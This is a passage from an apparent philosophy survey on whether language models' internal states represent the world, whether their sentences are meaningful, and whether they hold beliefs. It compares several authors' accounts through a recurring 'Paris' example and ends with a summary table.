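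Cojocariu reports that sentences using a word for something in front of the speaker, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", cluster more tightly in a language model's vector space than general sentences such as "dogs are social animals". He interprets this pattern as a trace of the writers' experience, which the model preserves without having had any experience itself. The finding fits that interpretation but gives little help in choosing between the candidates. He reports no measurements of the pattern's strength and no intervention to show that models use it. The sentences about particular scenes may also cluster just because their wording is more similar.

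The list of candidates may be too short. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training could favour states that track features of the world for which people have no concept. The Paris state, for example, might respond to some mixture of the city, its suburbs and a certain kind of travel writing. Researchers who test only the four familiar candidates would then find that each fits fairly well but not exactly.

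### What the sentences mean

Even if the Paris state represents only patterns in text, the output "Paris is the capital of France" might still be meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière link an output's meaning to the model's internal states, holding that an output has a meaning of its own if states with content help cause it. Grindrod argues that sentences can inherit their meaning from an existing language, regardless of the model's internal states. He supports this with Evans's account of names and Millikan's theory of language.

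Evans divided the people who use a name into producers and consumers. Producers know the bearer and keep the use of the name connected to that person or place. Consumers only pick up the name from others, but they can still use it to refer to the bearer. On this account, residents of Paris are producers of its name, and someone who has only read about the city is a consumer. A language model could be a consumer too. This would also explain what goes wrong with an invented name like Wilson Brown, which has no producers to keep it connected to a player.

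On Millikan's theory, people keep copying words because those words have served some purpose between speakers and hearers. A new use of "Paris" gets its function from the earlier uses it copies. This gives a good reason to treat a model differently from ants that happen to trace the word in sand, because the model writes "Paris" as a result of how people used the word before, while the ants' marks don't copy anything. The theory also covers new sentences, since their words and the rules for combining them are copies.

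In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the opposite conclusion from two premises. The first is that a sentence has a meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions. "Paris" can refer to the French capital, a town in Texas or a Trojan prince, so we need to know which one the speaker meant. They extend this to all expressions, because every expression has many possible interpretations and something has to select one. The second premise is that language models lack the attitudes that could select an interpretation, since models trained purely on text have no information about the things their words are supposed to refer to.

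The first premise creates a problem for the appeal to Evans. Someone who repeats a name normally intends to use it as others do, and it isn't obvious that a model intends anything. This is less of a problem for Millikan's theory, because the history of copying explains much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain by intentions. That history may not be enough for an ambiguous word, since "Paris" has been copied in all three uses. But something inside the model may settle which use it is copying. If the model is writing about Texas, and researchers can make it write about the Seine instead by changing one state, that state selects the use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that selecting an interpretation isn't the same as intending one, but they would then need to explain why an intention is required.

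Their second premise depends on the dispute about internal states. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about the causal chain, a model trained on text does have information about Paris. But that wouldn't give the model intentions, so someone could accept that the Paris state represents the city and still deny that the output means anything. Conversely, on Grindrod's argument, a model whose states represent only patterns in text could still produce a meaningful sentence. So we can't tell what the sentence means from evidence about the Paris state alone, or what the state represents from a sensible answer about Paris.

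### From representation to belief

A belief is a *propositional attitude*, an attitude to something that can be true or false, such as the claim that Paris is in France. A state that only represents Paris isn't a belief, because it doesn't represent anything as true of the city. To believe a proposition, a model must also do more than encode it. Given a novel in which Paris is the capital of Germany, the model has to encode that claim to continue the story, but it shouldn't repeat the claim when asked about real geography.

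*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the hypothesis that models represent whether sentences are true, as they represent directions and colours. Tracking truth helps with many of the tasks that training rewards. If researchers found a state that represents truth, they might be able to correct the model by changing that state. But a state that separates true sentences from false ones could instead be tracking what people commonly write. Testing it on popular myths would help distinguish the two, since myths are false but common in text.

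Beliefs also combine with desires to guide action. Someone who believes the Louvre is in Paris and wants to visit it will book a trip there, and will change the plan if they learn the museum is closed. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look at how language models behave in games. They find behaviour that suggests the kind of rich plans that beliefs and desires would produce, but don't regard the evidence as decisive. They reject the argument that a model can't represent the world because its developers trained it only to predict words. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) also draws on theories of content to ask whether models have propositional attitudes.

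If a model did have beliefs, it might be unclear what had them. Many current systems combine a language model with a search tool, a stored memory and a program that runs the model repeatedly. The memory might record that the Louvre is closed while the language model's weights still make "open" the more likely answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to another part or to the whole system, and suggest that different parts may get their contents from different histories. This matters when testing for beliefs, because someone who tested only the language model would conclude that the system thinks the museum is open.

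The table below lists what each account implies about the Paris state. The row on deployment functions assumes that people use the model to find out facts.

| Account | After pre-training | After fine-tuning for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest statistical dependence | A pattern in text | A pattern in text |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Co-occurrence statistics | Human beliefs |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Perhaps the city, though more plausible for games | The city, if tuning selected the state for tracking it |
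| *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* | Probably not the city, since the task is to produce likely text | The city, if the model exploits a matching structure to give appropriate answers |
| Cojocariu | Patterns of language, with no contact with the city | The same, with a standard borrowed from raters |
| Deployment functions | The city, if the state helps with those facts | The city, if the state helps with those facts |
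| Richmond | Whichever content best models the state for the purpose at hand | The same |
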